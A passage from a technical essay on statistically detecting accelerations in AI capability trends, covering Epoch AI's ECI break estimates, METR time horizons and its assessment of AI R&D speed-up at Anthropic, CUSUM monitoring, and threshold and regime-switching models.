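The slope is $b_1$ before the date $\tau$ and $b_2$ after it, and the index does not jump at $\tau$. Epoch AI tried 5,000 values of $\tau$ on the 17 records of its extended series, which ended in December 2025, and kept the one with the smallest RSS, 8 April 2024. The fitted slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, which Epoch AI reports as an acceleration of about 90%. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes is 1.3 to 3.1. The same method gave an acceleration of 40% in October 2024 for METR's time horizons.

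Epoch AI chose between the straight and the broken line by the BIC. With 17 points, this means choosing the broken line whenever the largest $F$ is above about 5.5. Andrews's table gives a stricter critical value of 9.1 when one parameter changes and the search leaves out 10% at each end, as this one did. Epoch's published BIC values imply an $F$ of about 10, so the acceleration narrowly passes Andrews's test as well.

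Epoch also resampled its records 2,000 times, and the broken line beat the straight one on the BIC in about 80% of the samples. Epoch drew these samples from the real records, so the 80% measures how much the result depends on particular models. Christiano asked how often an unbroken trend would produce such a result by chance, and answering that requires samples from an unbroken trend, as in the bootstrap above.

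### Why a connected line gives an early date

The estimated break, in April 2024, came five months before the first reasoning models, which are the obvious explanation for it. Part of that gap comes from requiring the two trend lines to meet at the break.

One line through the ECI data runs from GPT-4 (126.19, 14 March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.00, 20 June 2024), rising 3.81 points in 464 days, or 3.0 points a year. A second runs from o1-mini (136.64, 12 September 2024) to Claude Fable 5 (162.48, 9 June 2026), rising 25.84 points in 635 days, or 14.9 points a year. On 12 September 2024 the first line is at 130.7, which is 6.0 points below o1-mini. The second line is steeper by 11.9 points a year, so if it is extended backwards, it meets the first $6.0/11.9 = 0.5$ years earlier, on about 13 March 2024.

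In general, if a trend jumps by $J$ points at a break and its slope rises from $b_1$ to $b_2$, the two lines cross

$$\frac{J}{b_2 - b_1}$$

years before the break. A connected fit can only account for the jump by starting the faster growth early. The bigger the jump and the smaller the change in slope, the larger the error. Epoch AI's own separate trend lines, which rise by 6 and 14 points a year, are 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024 and cross in early February.

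A least-squares fit to all 18 records confirms this. Two lines that meet on 12 September 2024 leave an RSS of 91. Moving the meeting point back to 20 June reduces the RSS to 53, and moving it to 29 February gives the minimum of 31. Any earlier date back to March 2023 fits equally well, because GPT-4 is then the only record on the first line. If the lines need not meet, the best fit has its break in September and an RSS of 19. The estimated date of the change is therefore September 2024 if the model allows a jump, and February 2024 or earlier if it does not.

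This could also explain a puzzle in METR's data. One analyst fitted two connected line segments to the record time horizons, then repeatedly deleted a random fifth of the points and re-estimated the date of the break. Half of the estimates fell between late February and early May 2024, and 95% came before mid-May. He concluded that reasoning models don't quite fit the timing, because the faster trend began months before they appeared and already included several models without reasoning.

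The jump doesn't explain this case. In the version of METR's data that Epoch AI used, the time horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 29.6 minutes for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which is a reasoning model. A line between the two passes through 26 minutes on 12 September 2024. The reasoning model o1-preview, released that day, had a time horizon of 22 minutes. A second line from o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.5 (289 minutes, November 2025) crosses the first in early November 2024, after the first reasoning models were released and close to Epoch's estimate of October. The estimate for o1-preview has a wide interval, from 12 to 41 minutes, so a modest jump is possible, but there is no reason in the data to assume one.

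A single model probably accounts for the early break dates. They cluster just before mid-May 2024, and GPT-4o came out on 13 May. METR put GPT-4o's time horizon at about 9 minutes, barely above the 8.6 minutes of a GPT-4 version from the previous November. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released five weeks later, reached 19 minutes. A fitted line whose segments must meet tends to bend at the last low point before a climb. If that happened here, the narrow range of dates reflects GPT-4o's strong influence on the fit and is poor evidence that the growth rate changed that spring.

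Casini and Perron note that the date of a break can be estimated more precisely when the change is large relative to the scatter, and that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow for small breaks. In Hansen's GDP example, one method gives a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, and a more cautious one gives 1981 to 2011.

### METR's doubling times

METR's own figures suggest a much larger acceleration than 40%. METR (2026) revised its time horizons in January 2026, raising the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and published doubling times for three periods:

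| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full series from 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Released since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

At a doubling every 89 days, the horizon grows 17-fold in a year.

The table is not a break test. Its periods overlap because the full series includes the recent models, and METR gives confidence intervals for the first two rows but not the last. People also chose January 2024 after seeing the data, which is the problem the sup-F test is designed to correct.

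The estimated growth rate also depends on the tasks. The revision lowered the horizon of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214. This shortened the doubling time between the two models from about 160 days to 110, although neither model changed. METR did not retest any model from before 2023, so the full series joins old measurements to new ones. METR calls the trend somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. It is therefore hard to choose between "40% faster" and "more than twice as fast", but growth since 2024 is faster than the full-series average on both task sets.

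### Letting curves compete on forecasts

All of these tests measure how well a trend fits the data used to estimate it, while cross-validation measures how well it forecasts data left out of the fit. In the expanding-window version, the analyst fits each candidate curve to the data up to some early date, forecasts the following months and records the errors. The analyst then adds one observation to the window and repeats the process until the data run out.

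A straight line fitted to the five ECI records available on 20 June 2024 would have predicted 129.2 for the record on 12 September and 129.8 for the one on 17 December. The actual scores were 136.6 and 142.7, so the errors are 7.4 and 12.9 points. The root mean square error (RMSE) for that window is 10.5 points.

In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI applied this method to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index for WeirdML V2. Epoch compared eight curves for each measure.

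| Curve | Formula | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | Constant |
| Reasoning split | A separate line for each type of model | Constant within each type, with a possible jump |
| Connected line | One line or two that meet, chosen by BIC | At most one change of slope |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Rises very slowly |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Rises steadily |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | Rises at a pace set by $p$ |
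| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Rises in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Becomes infinite at time $t_0$ |

The first forecasts used data up to January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI calculated errors for the next data point and for 3, 6, 9 and 12 months ahead, and chose the six-month error as its main criterion before comparing the curves. It then checked the ranking by leaving out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data for the daily series. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials.

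On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single line with no acceleration fit best.

Several accelerating curves came close on each individual measure. Epoch AI warns that its check on the ranking is approximate and does not replace a formal test. The caveats about the focus on programming and mathematics and about WeirdML's short history also apply.

 

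Cross-validation penalises a curve that fits noise, but it cannot correct for how analysts chose the curves, and the idea of separating reasoning models from the rest came from looking at the same period. A line for reasoning models also needs at least two such models before it can forecast anything, so its success is not evidence that anyone could have predicted the jump in mid-2024. The choice of curves also somewhat favoured acceleration, because the smooth curves cannot describe slowing growth and only the reasoning split and the connected line could have shown a slowdown.

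### Which causes the timing can separate

Analysts have proposed reasoning models, reinforcement learning, and better training data as causes of the acceleration. Reinforcement learning here means training a model by rewarding successful attempts, especially on tasks where a computer can check the answer. An older technique, which rewards answers that human raters prefer, can be ruled out because OpenAI's InstructGPT used it in January 2022, more than two years before any of the estimated breaks.

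Reasoning models can't explain all of the rise in 2024 either. The ECI record was already rising at 11.5 points a year between February and June, before any of them were available. Models without reasoning then kept up a similar pace. Excluding GPT-4, nine models set records in Epoch AI's non-reasoning series, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and all of them lie within a point of a line that climbs 10.8 points a year. Reasoning models have improved only 1.3 times as fast. Better data, larger training runs or undisclosed reinforcement learning could have caused the earlier rise. Some observers suspected that such reinforcement learning was used in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at programming for its time. Release dates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because developers seldom reveal when they adopted a method.

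The jump in September 2024 is easier to explain, because some models exist in versions with and without reasoning. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 25 days later. Epoch AI's compute estimates assume that both had the same initial training, on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and that R1 used about 18% more compute in total. V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scores 139.7. Better data for the initial training can't account for this 6.6-point gain, since that part of their training was the same. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model on the same day, and the "Thinking" version scores 5.7 points higher than the "Instruct" version. Both gaps are about as large as the jump in the frontier series.

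The DeepSeek pair also helps to explain why METR's series has no visible jump. V3's time horizon is 18 minutes and R1's is 27, a gain of about half a doubling. At the usual rate of about 5 ECI points per doubling, a gain of 6.6 points should correspond to 1.3 doublings. Reasoning seems to have helped less on METR's tasks than on the tests in the ECI, at least at first.

These comparisons do not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of reasoning itself. R1 had more reinforcement learning than V3, but it also writes much longer answers, which takes more computation per answer. Epoch AI makes the same point about the whole field, where heavier reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months. Separating them would take experiments that vary one at a time, such as limiting how much a reasoning model may write. The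 lack of acceleration on WeirdML, a kind of task that developers had not focused on in training, is only weak evidence for reinforcement learning as the cause.

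## Detecting a new change while it is happening

The 2024 change is fairly easy to study because developers have released two years' worth of models since then. An analyst checking whether growth is speeding up today has data from only the last few models, so a real change takes months to detect.

### How long a doubling stays hidden

Suppose that growth in the ECI doubles today, from 14 points a year to 28. In three months, the new trend line will be 3.5 points above the old one. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score extends about 3.3 points to either side, so if a model with an equally wide interval scored exactly on the new line, its interval would barely exclude the old one.

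Several models together give a better answer, but they take time to arrive. The 13 records set by reasoning models scatter around their trend line with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If $r$ records a year arrive at even intervals for $T$ years after a break, and each scatters by $\sigma$, the standard error of the new slope is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \sigma\sqrt{\frac{12}{rT^3}}.$$

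The time is cubed because waiting longer brings in more models and also spreads them further apart, which steadies the line. An analyst who has half as much time since the break has a slope that is 2.8 times less certain. With one record every 53 days, the recent average, the exact figures are:

| Records since the break | Time they span | 95% margin on the new slope (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
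| 3 | 3.5 months | ±11.5 |
| 4 | 5 months | ±7.2 |
| 5 | 7 months | ±5.1 |
| 7 | 10 months | ±3.1 |
| 13 | 21 months | ±1.2 |

If growth doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, three records would give an estimate of 28, plus or minus 11.5, which just excludes the old rate. If growth rose by only 40%, to 19.6 points a year, the same test would need five records, or about seven months.

These figures are optimistic because they assume the analyst knows the date of the break, when in practice people pick it after seeing the scores. They also leave out errors that recent models share. If scatter around the line were the only error, the interval for a single model would be about ±2 points instead of ±3.3. Part of the difference probably comes from the newest benchmarks, whose difficulty is still uncertain. A mistake about their difficulty moves all the recent scores together, so it can tilt the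 end of the series without adding scatter.

In the formula, the waiting time grows with the two-thirds power of the noise, so doubling the noise makes the wait 1.6 times as long. Four times as many informative models would cut the waiting time by 37%. In the simulations in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the same fourfold difference brought detection forward by 27%.

Measurements may well get noisier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), part of METR's evaluation work on public models, warns that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If the best models progress faster and saturate the available tests sooner, those tests will show only part of a real acceleration.

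### False alarms and delays

Checking after every release makes a false alarm more likely. An analyst who compares each new record with the old trend line, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten records. At the recent pace, ten records take less than a year and a half.

Quality inspectors in factories had the same problem, and in 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. In place of a separate verdict on each observation, it keeps a running total of the surplus. For the ECI, let $e_k$ be the number of points by which record $k$ beats the old line. Then

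$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + e_k - 0.6),$$

and the alarm goes off when $S$ passes a threshold that the analyst fixed in advance. The allowance of 0.6 points is half the usual scatter. It drains the total when scores are merely ordinary, and the total never drops below zero, so a bad year does not build up credit against a later acceleration.

The last three ECI records in the September 2026 data sit −0.9, +1.6 and +0.5 points from Epoch AI's line. The total therefore goes from 0 to 1.0 to 0.9. (A proper monitor would use a line fixed before those models came out. Epoch's line includes them, which makes the residuals a little too small.)

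A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The table assumes a record every 53 days, independent errors and an old trend that the analyst knows exactly. The delays are for models that fall exactly on the new trend line, so with real scatter, detection would often come one record earlier or later.

| Threshold | Average wait for a false alarm | Delay if growth doubles | Delay if growth rises by 40% |
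|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 points | 1.6 years | 53 days | 106 days |
| 2.4 points | 5.7 years | 106 days | 159 days |
| 4.8 points | 49 years | 106 days | 212 days |

The strictest rule almost never raises a false alarm, but it takes seven months to detect a 40% acceleration. That delay may be acceptable if the response to an alarm is to stop a training run, because a false alarm would be disruptive. When the response is to collect better data, a false alarm every year or two does little harm, so the low threshold makes more sense.

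Anthropic's process with METR was roughly a closer look at better data. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that the company started the process earlier in 2026 because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published the result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November, after its staff had worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and METR accepted no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

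Anthropic gave METR much more access than outsiders usually get. A list quoted by thezvi includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute by area, headcount, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. According to Bot Mutiny, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

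Three different ranges surround METR's central estimate of 1.9 for the speed-up in Anthropic's AECI scores, and press accounts have tended to blur them.

| Range | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 | The 95% confidence interval of the main AECI estimate |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Estimates from other reasonable choices of analysis |
| 1.3 or 3 | Values of Anthropic's true speed-up that would not surprise METR |

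The last row is METR's judgement that the company's progress on well-specified tasks is "around twice" the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR did not calculate this from a formula or attach a probability to it. thezvi labels it a confidence interval, which makes it sound firmer than it is. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reports disagreement within the team.

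The middle row matters most for judging whether there was any acceleration at all. The confidence interval is well above 1, but it assumes that the chosen method is right. Other defensible methods bring the estimate down to 1.1, which would mean almost no change. This variation should be expected with only a year of data after the break, because each choice about which models to include can change the new slope substantially.

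Anthropic's own figures for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, are an extreme example of how the estimated speed-up depends on where the break is placed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.86 times) if the break is at Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, but from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year (4.28 times) if it is at the next model, Opus 4.6, in February 2026. The second estimate rests almost entirely on the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which were only about two months apart. For later models, according to thezvi, Anthropic's documentation gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5.

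The figure of 1.9 is also an average over the year. If the growth rate had climbed steadily from its old level in October 2025 and averaged 1.9 times that level, it would have reached 2.8 times by October 2026. METR says its estimate could be too low, partly because there are signs of a further rise recently. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong (dprkay, 2026) guesses at a similar pattern, with a rate of about 1.5 for much of 2026 and about 2 only recently. Nobody can use the published scores to tell a curve like that from a single break.

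### One step at Mythos, or a steeper line

A single jump is the obvious alternative explanation to a lasting acceleration. Mythos Preview belongs to a new family of models that is larger than Anthropic's Opus line, and a company can build a much larger model once without improving any faster afterwards.

Anthropic's comparison of the two families supported this at first. The company fitted a line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, while Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1.0 point above it. If better research methods had sped up progress across Anthropic, the next Opus model should have benefited too.

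In April, though, a single step and a steeper slope would have produced nearly the same score for Mythos Preview. If the trend had been rising by an extra 14 points a year since October 2025, it would have been about 7 points above the old trend by then, close to the observed 5.8. Only later models could distinguish the two. By October 2026, a single step would still leave Anthropic's best model about 6 points above the old trend, while a steeper slope would put it about 14 points above. That 8-point difference is large enough to detect even with errors of 3 points on each model.

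The unreleased models matter so much because they sit at the end of the series, where one point has the most influence on the slope. Anthropic finished training three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October, according to The Indian Express.

dprkay redrew METR's chart to see how much a jump could explain. A jump at Mythos fits well, but only together with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to put the new model to use raises the ratio to 1.69. So a jump takes away part of the acceleration and leaves a good deal of it. The second decimal means little, since these are refits of a published graph, and the commenter lists plain noise among the possible explanations.

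The Opus trend has also changed since April. In dprkay's version of the chart, the recent Opus line rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line, and Opus 5.5 has nearly caught up with the Mythos line. One possible reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation would produce only a one-time catch-up. Still, a jump confined to one large model no longer describes the data well.

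Two of the unreleased models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the new rate. Most of the extra support that unreleased models give the argument must therefore come from the newest ones.

Dates need as much care as scores, because dating models inconsistently can exaggerate a speed-up. Suppose an analyst dates older models by their release but the newest by the end of its training, two months before it could have been released. A rise that took 14 months then appears to take 12, and a growth rate that is 1.6 times the earlier one appears to be 1.9 times.

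METR found that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the steeper slope, but this may not rule out compute as a cause of the jump at Mythos. Individual models can fall above or below a steady compute trend, so one unusually large model may still have raised the score.

### Whether Anthropic was catching up

When METR repeated its analysis with models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

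The public data are consistent with METR's smaller figure, but also with no change at all. The ECI records show a weak second break, also in October 2025, after which the slope is 1.3 times as steep. A true ratio of 1.4 would be hard to confirm with eight months of records.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a third reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The industry's acceleration in 2024 was mostly at OpenAI, and Anthropic's models show nothing similar that year. Anthropic's acceleration came in late 2025 and appears in the ordinary ECI, even without internal models. Each company's growth rate roughly doubled once. On this view, Anthropic sped up because of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which produced gains there a year later than at OpenAI, and AI agents aren't needed to explain the change.

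This is a serious objection, and METR's own account leaves room for it, since METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. But the timing fits the theory poorly. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break, whereas OpenAI's trend changed with its first reasoning models. The theory works only if Anthropic scaled up this training much later than it adopted it, which may be true but which outsiders can't check. The theory also doesn't easily explain any further rise in the slope during 2026, because a late arrival should change the slope once and then produce a straight line.

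One developer overtaking another can also mislead a monitor. Suppose developer A is at 150 and gains 14 points a year, while developer B is at 145 and gains 28. B overtakes A after about four months. The slope of the frontier series doubles that day, although neither developer has changed its pace.

Revenue shows the same effect. Todd finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Most of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because Anthropic had been growing at 10 times a year and OpenAI at 3 to 4 times.

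Outsiders can test this using the ECI. Claude Fable 5 set the record in June 2026, but it was only half a point above Epoch's line. If Anthropic had been improving at twice the industry's pace for months and had only just taken the lead, it must have started from behind, and its next models should raise the record further above the line. If the two indices have similar scales and Anthropic releases its models promptly, the record should be about 7 points above the line by December 2026. If the record is still within a point or two of the line, either the acceleration has faded or it does not carry over to Epoch's tests.

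More generally, these scores may not reflect useful work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark trends with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. It also fell short of AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress.

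Naam's evidence is more about how useful AI is than about whether there was a break in Anthropic's trend. A trend can fall short of an aggressive forecast and still be speeding up, and four months is a very short series for judging a slope. He also uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company has not published comparable figures. But his point limits what the AECI can establish. METR confines its conclusion to well-specified tasks that software or another model can grade, and calls the link to messier work uncertain.

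### When the threshold is exactly two

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because a doubling of the pace of progress is a warning sign under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities. To meet the criterion, the acceleration must also be sustained and caused by AI.

In May 2026, before the Mythos results had settled, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered an internal survey on the use of AI models particularly weak. It objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited earlier research on how badly people judge their own gains from AI. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it can do the research alone.

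That case is close to what METR described in November. Staff told METR that AI was helping mainly as an assistant, with some early signs of independent contributions. The surveys had not become much easier to interpret. According to The Indian Express, users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure from a few months earlier, while capabilities were improving perhaps twice as fast. Either people overrate their gains or most of the extra output does little for the next model, so self-reported productivity is a poor measure of the pace of progress.

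In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

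In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The answer is less obvious because the speedup must be attributable to AI. If total growth is 1.9 times the old rate, the extra growth is 0.9 times the old rate. METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of that extra growth, or 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, short of a doubling. At the same share, AI alone would double the pace if total growth were 2.25 times the old rate, which is well inside METR's interval. The published numbers are therefore consistent with either answer, and the best guess depends on how one reads "attributable".

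With an estimate this uncertain, the rule for acting on it matters as much as the number. If Anthropic had to respond only once the whole confidence interval was above 2, the estimate would first have to reach about 2.5, assuming an interval as wide in proportion as METR's. That could take many more months if growth were still rising. If the company had to respond as soon as the interval included 2, it would have to respond now. The second rule is better suited to an early warning, though it would produce more false alarms.

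Outsiders cannot narrow the range because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR could only say that redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them, and they did. It acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgement more than is ideal. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish as announcing that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. The most useful addition would be an estimate of AI's share of the acceleration for each quarter since October 2025. If that share rose along with the pace, it would be much harder to explain as a late gain from reasoning models.

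## Fitting threshold and regime-switching models

A break test estimates when a trend changed, but forecasters also need to know what the change depended on. If progress sped up because training runs passed a certain size, it will probably stay fast while runs remain above that size, but if the cause was temporary, progress may slow again. In threshold and regime-switching models, a series has two or more regimes, each with its own parameters. The models differ in what determines the regime.

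### The models and the questions they answer

Threshold regression splits the data by the value of an observed variable. Hansen (2000), in *Sample Splitting and Threshold Estimation*, gives the size of a firm as an example, since large and small firms may behave differently. For AI, let $g_t$ be the gain in the ECI record during quarter $t$ and let $q_t$ be the logarithm of the training compute used for the largest model so far. Then

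$$g_t = \begin{cases} \mu_1 + \varepsilon_t & \text{if } q_t \le \gamma, \\ \mu_2 + \varepsilon_t & \text{if } q_t > \gamma, \end{cases}$$

where $\gamma$ is the threshold, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average gains on either side of it, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. The model answers the question of whether progress is faster above some amount of compute.

The statistician Howell Tong developed a version for time series in the late 1970s, the self-exciting threshold autoregression. Its regime depends on an earlier value of the series itself:

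$$g_t = \begin{cases} a_1 + b_1 g_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t & \text{if } g_{t-d} \le \gamma, \\ a_2 + b_2 g_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t & \text{if } g_{t-d} > \gamma. \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the delay parameter. With $d = 2$ and $\gamma = 3$, a gain of more than three points puts the series into the fast regime two quarters later. An analyst could also use the level of the ECI as the threshold variable to test whether AI models speed up research once they are capable enough to help with it.

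A smooth-transition model replaces the sudden switch with an S-shaped curve:

$$g_t = \mu_1 + (\mu_2 - \mu_1)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(q_t-\gamma)}} + \varepsilon_t.$$

If $\kappa$ is very large, this is the threshold model again. If it is small, growth changes gradually as $q_t$ rises. An estimate of $\kappa$ would therefore help determine whether a trend changed abruptly or gradually.

The economist James Hamilton introduced the Markov-switching model to macroeconomics in 1989, in a study of US recessions. It needs no threshold variable. The gain is $g_t = \mu_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t$, where $s_t$ is an unobserved regime, and the series moves from regime $i$ to regime $j$ with a fixed probability $p_{ij}$ each quarter. The fit gives the probability that each past quarter belonged to the fast regime and an estimate of how long such a regime usually lasts. Unlike a break model, it allows the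 old growth rate to return.

In a hysteretic model the series enters the fast regime at one threshold and leaves it at a lower one. Chien, Ning and Huang (2025), in *Hysteretic Multivariate Bayesian Structural GARCH Model with Soft Information*, describe a rule of this form:

$$R_t = \begin{cases} \text{slow} & \text{if } q_{t-d} \le \gamma_L, \\ \text{fast} & \text{if } q_{t-d} > \gamma_U, \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

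If the two thresholds are equal, this is the ordinary threshold model. Suppose progress speeds up once training runs exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, and the staff and tools developers acquire along the way keep it fast until runs shrink below 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Progress at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is then slow while runs are growing, but fast if they have shrunk from above 10²⁶ FLOP. Cutting compute back to that level wouldn't restore the old pace, which would matter to anyone hoping to slow AI progress by limiting compute.

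Ma, Li and Tong (2025), in *Modelling time series of counts with hysteresis*, object to the name of the rule above and call it a buffer, because the regime stays as it was while the series is between the thresholds. In their version, the direction of the last change determines which threshold applies. They trace the idea to a 1980 paper by Tong and K. S. Lim, who used one equation for the Canadian lynx population when it was rising and another when it was falling.

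If each regime has two coefficients, as in Tong's equation, the models need the following numbers of parameters, apart from the size of the noise:

| Model | What decides the regime | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold regression | An observed variable and one threshold | 5 |
| Self-exciting threshold | An earlier value of the series | 6 |
| Smooth transition with a delay | An observed variable, with a gradual switch | 7 |
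| Markov switching | An unobserved state | 6 |
| Hysteretic | Two thresholds, a delay and the previous regime | 7 |

### A threshold in the ECI record

An analyst estimates the threshold and the delay by trying all the reasonable values:

1. List the candidate thresholds, usually the observed values of $q$, and leave out any that would put too few observations on one side. List the candidate delays as well.
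2. For each pair, split the data, fit both regimes and add up the squared residuals.
3. Keep the pair with the smallest RSS.
4. Simulate many artificial series that have only one regime, run the whole search on each, and count how often the improvement in fit is as large as in the real data.

The last step is necessary because there is no threshold if nothing changed. When $\mu_1 = \mu_2$, every value of $\gamma$ fits equally well, and the standard tables for the $F$ statistic are valid only when this cannot happen. A sup-F scan over unknown dates has the same problem and needs the same remedy.

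Economists have much more data for fitting these models. The worked example in Estima's *Hansen Econometrica 1996*, a help page for statistical software, runs the search on 174 quarterly growth rates of US output from 1947 to 1990. It considers three possible delays and uses 1,000 artificial series.

Taking the ECI record at the end of each quarter puts it into the same form. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the quarterly gains from the second quarter of 2023 to the second quarter of 2026 are 0, 0, 0, 0.3, 3.5, 6.6, 6.0, 2.0, 2.9, 2.5, 5.1, 3.5 and 3.9 points. With the record at the start of the quarter as the threshold variable, the best threshold lies between 126.2 and 126.5. The average gain is 0.1 points a quarter below it and 4.0 above it, and the split reduces the RSS from 63 to 21. A threshold between 126.5 and 130.0 gives an RSS of 30. Hansen's method for a confidence interval keeps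 every threshold that fits nearly as well as the best one. Taken at face value with only 13 observations, it gives a 95% interval from 126.2 to 130.0.

The apparently precise threshold of 126 is not evidence that AI progress changes at that score. A record never goes down, so sorting the quarters by capability is the same as sorting them by date, and a threshold regression on such a series is equivalent to a test for a break in time. GPT-4 scored 126, and no model beat it until the end of February 2024. The best threshold separates the first four quarters from the last nine, exactly as a break on 1 April 2024 would. Epoch AI's estimated break falls a week later.

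### Why the delay and the second threshold cannot be estimated

Compute has the same limitation as a threshold variable. Suppose that the largest training run used 10²⁵ FLOP in January 2024, that this figure doubles every six months, and that progress speeds up in January 2025. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with a delay of 12 months explains the date perfectly. So does a threshold of 2 × 10²⁵ with a delay of six months, or 4 × 10²⁵ with no delay. If the switch happens at time $\tau$, the data provide one equation,

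$$q_{\tau-d} = \gamma,$$

for two unknowns. Any delay will do if the analyst adjusts the threshold to match. Only a variable that crosses the threshold several times can separate the two, which is why the method works better for economic growth, which rises and falls every few years.

The compute figures are also imprecise. If compute doubles every six months, the 90% interval for GPT-4's training compute covers about 15 months of growth, so the estimated delay could easily be off by a year even if the threshold were known.

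The growth rate of the ECI rises and falls, so it could in principle serve as the threshold variable, but it depends too much on release dates. OpenAI's o3 came out 16 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored 2.4 points higher, a rate of 55 points a year. Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the previous record by 2.0 points after 104 days, a rate of 7 points a year. Quarterly gains are steadier, but they are also sensitive to release dates. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on 31 March 2025, and a one-day delay would have changed the gains for those two quarters from 2.0 and 2.9 points to 0 and 4.8. Chien and colleagues had a similar problem with share prices, which cross any fixed threshold more often when markets are volatile. They filter out the changes in volatility before assigning regimes, but they have five years of daily prices, far more data than the ECI provides.

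Hysteresis is even harder to fit, because the lower threshold $\gamma_L$ matters only when the variable falls. The highest ECI score and the largest training run to date cannot fall, so every value of $\gamma_L$ fits the data equally well. Training compute can fall from one new model to the next, but developers seldom publish those figures.

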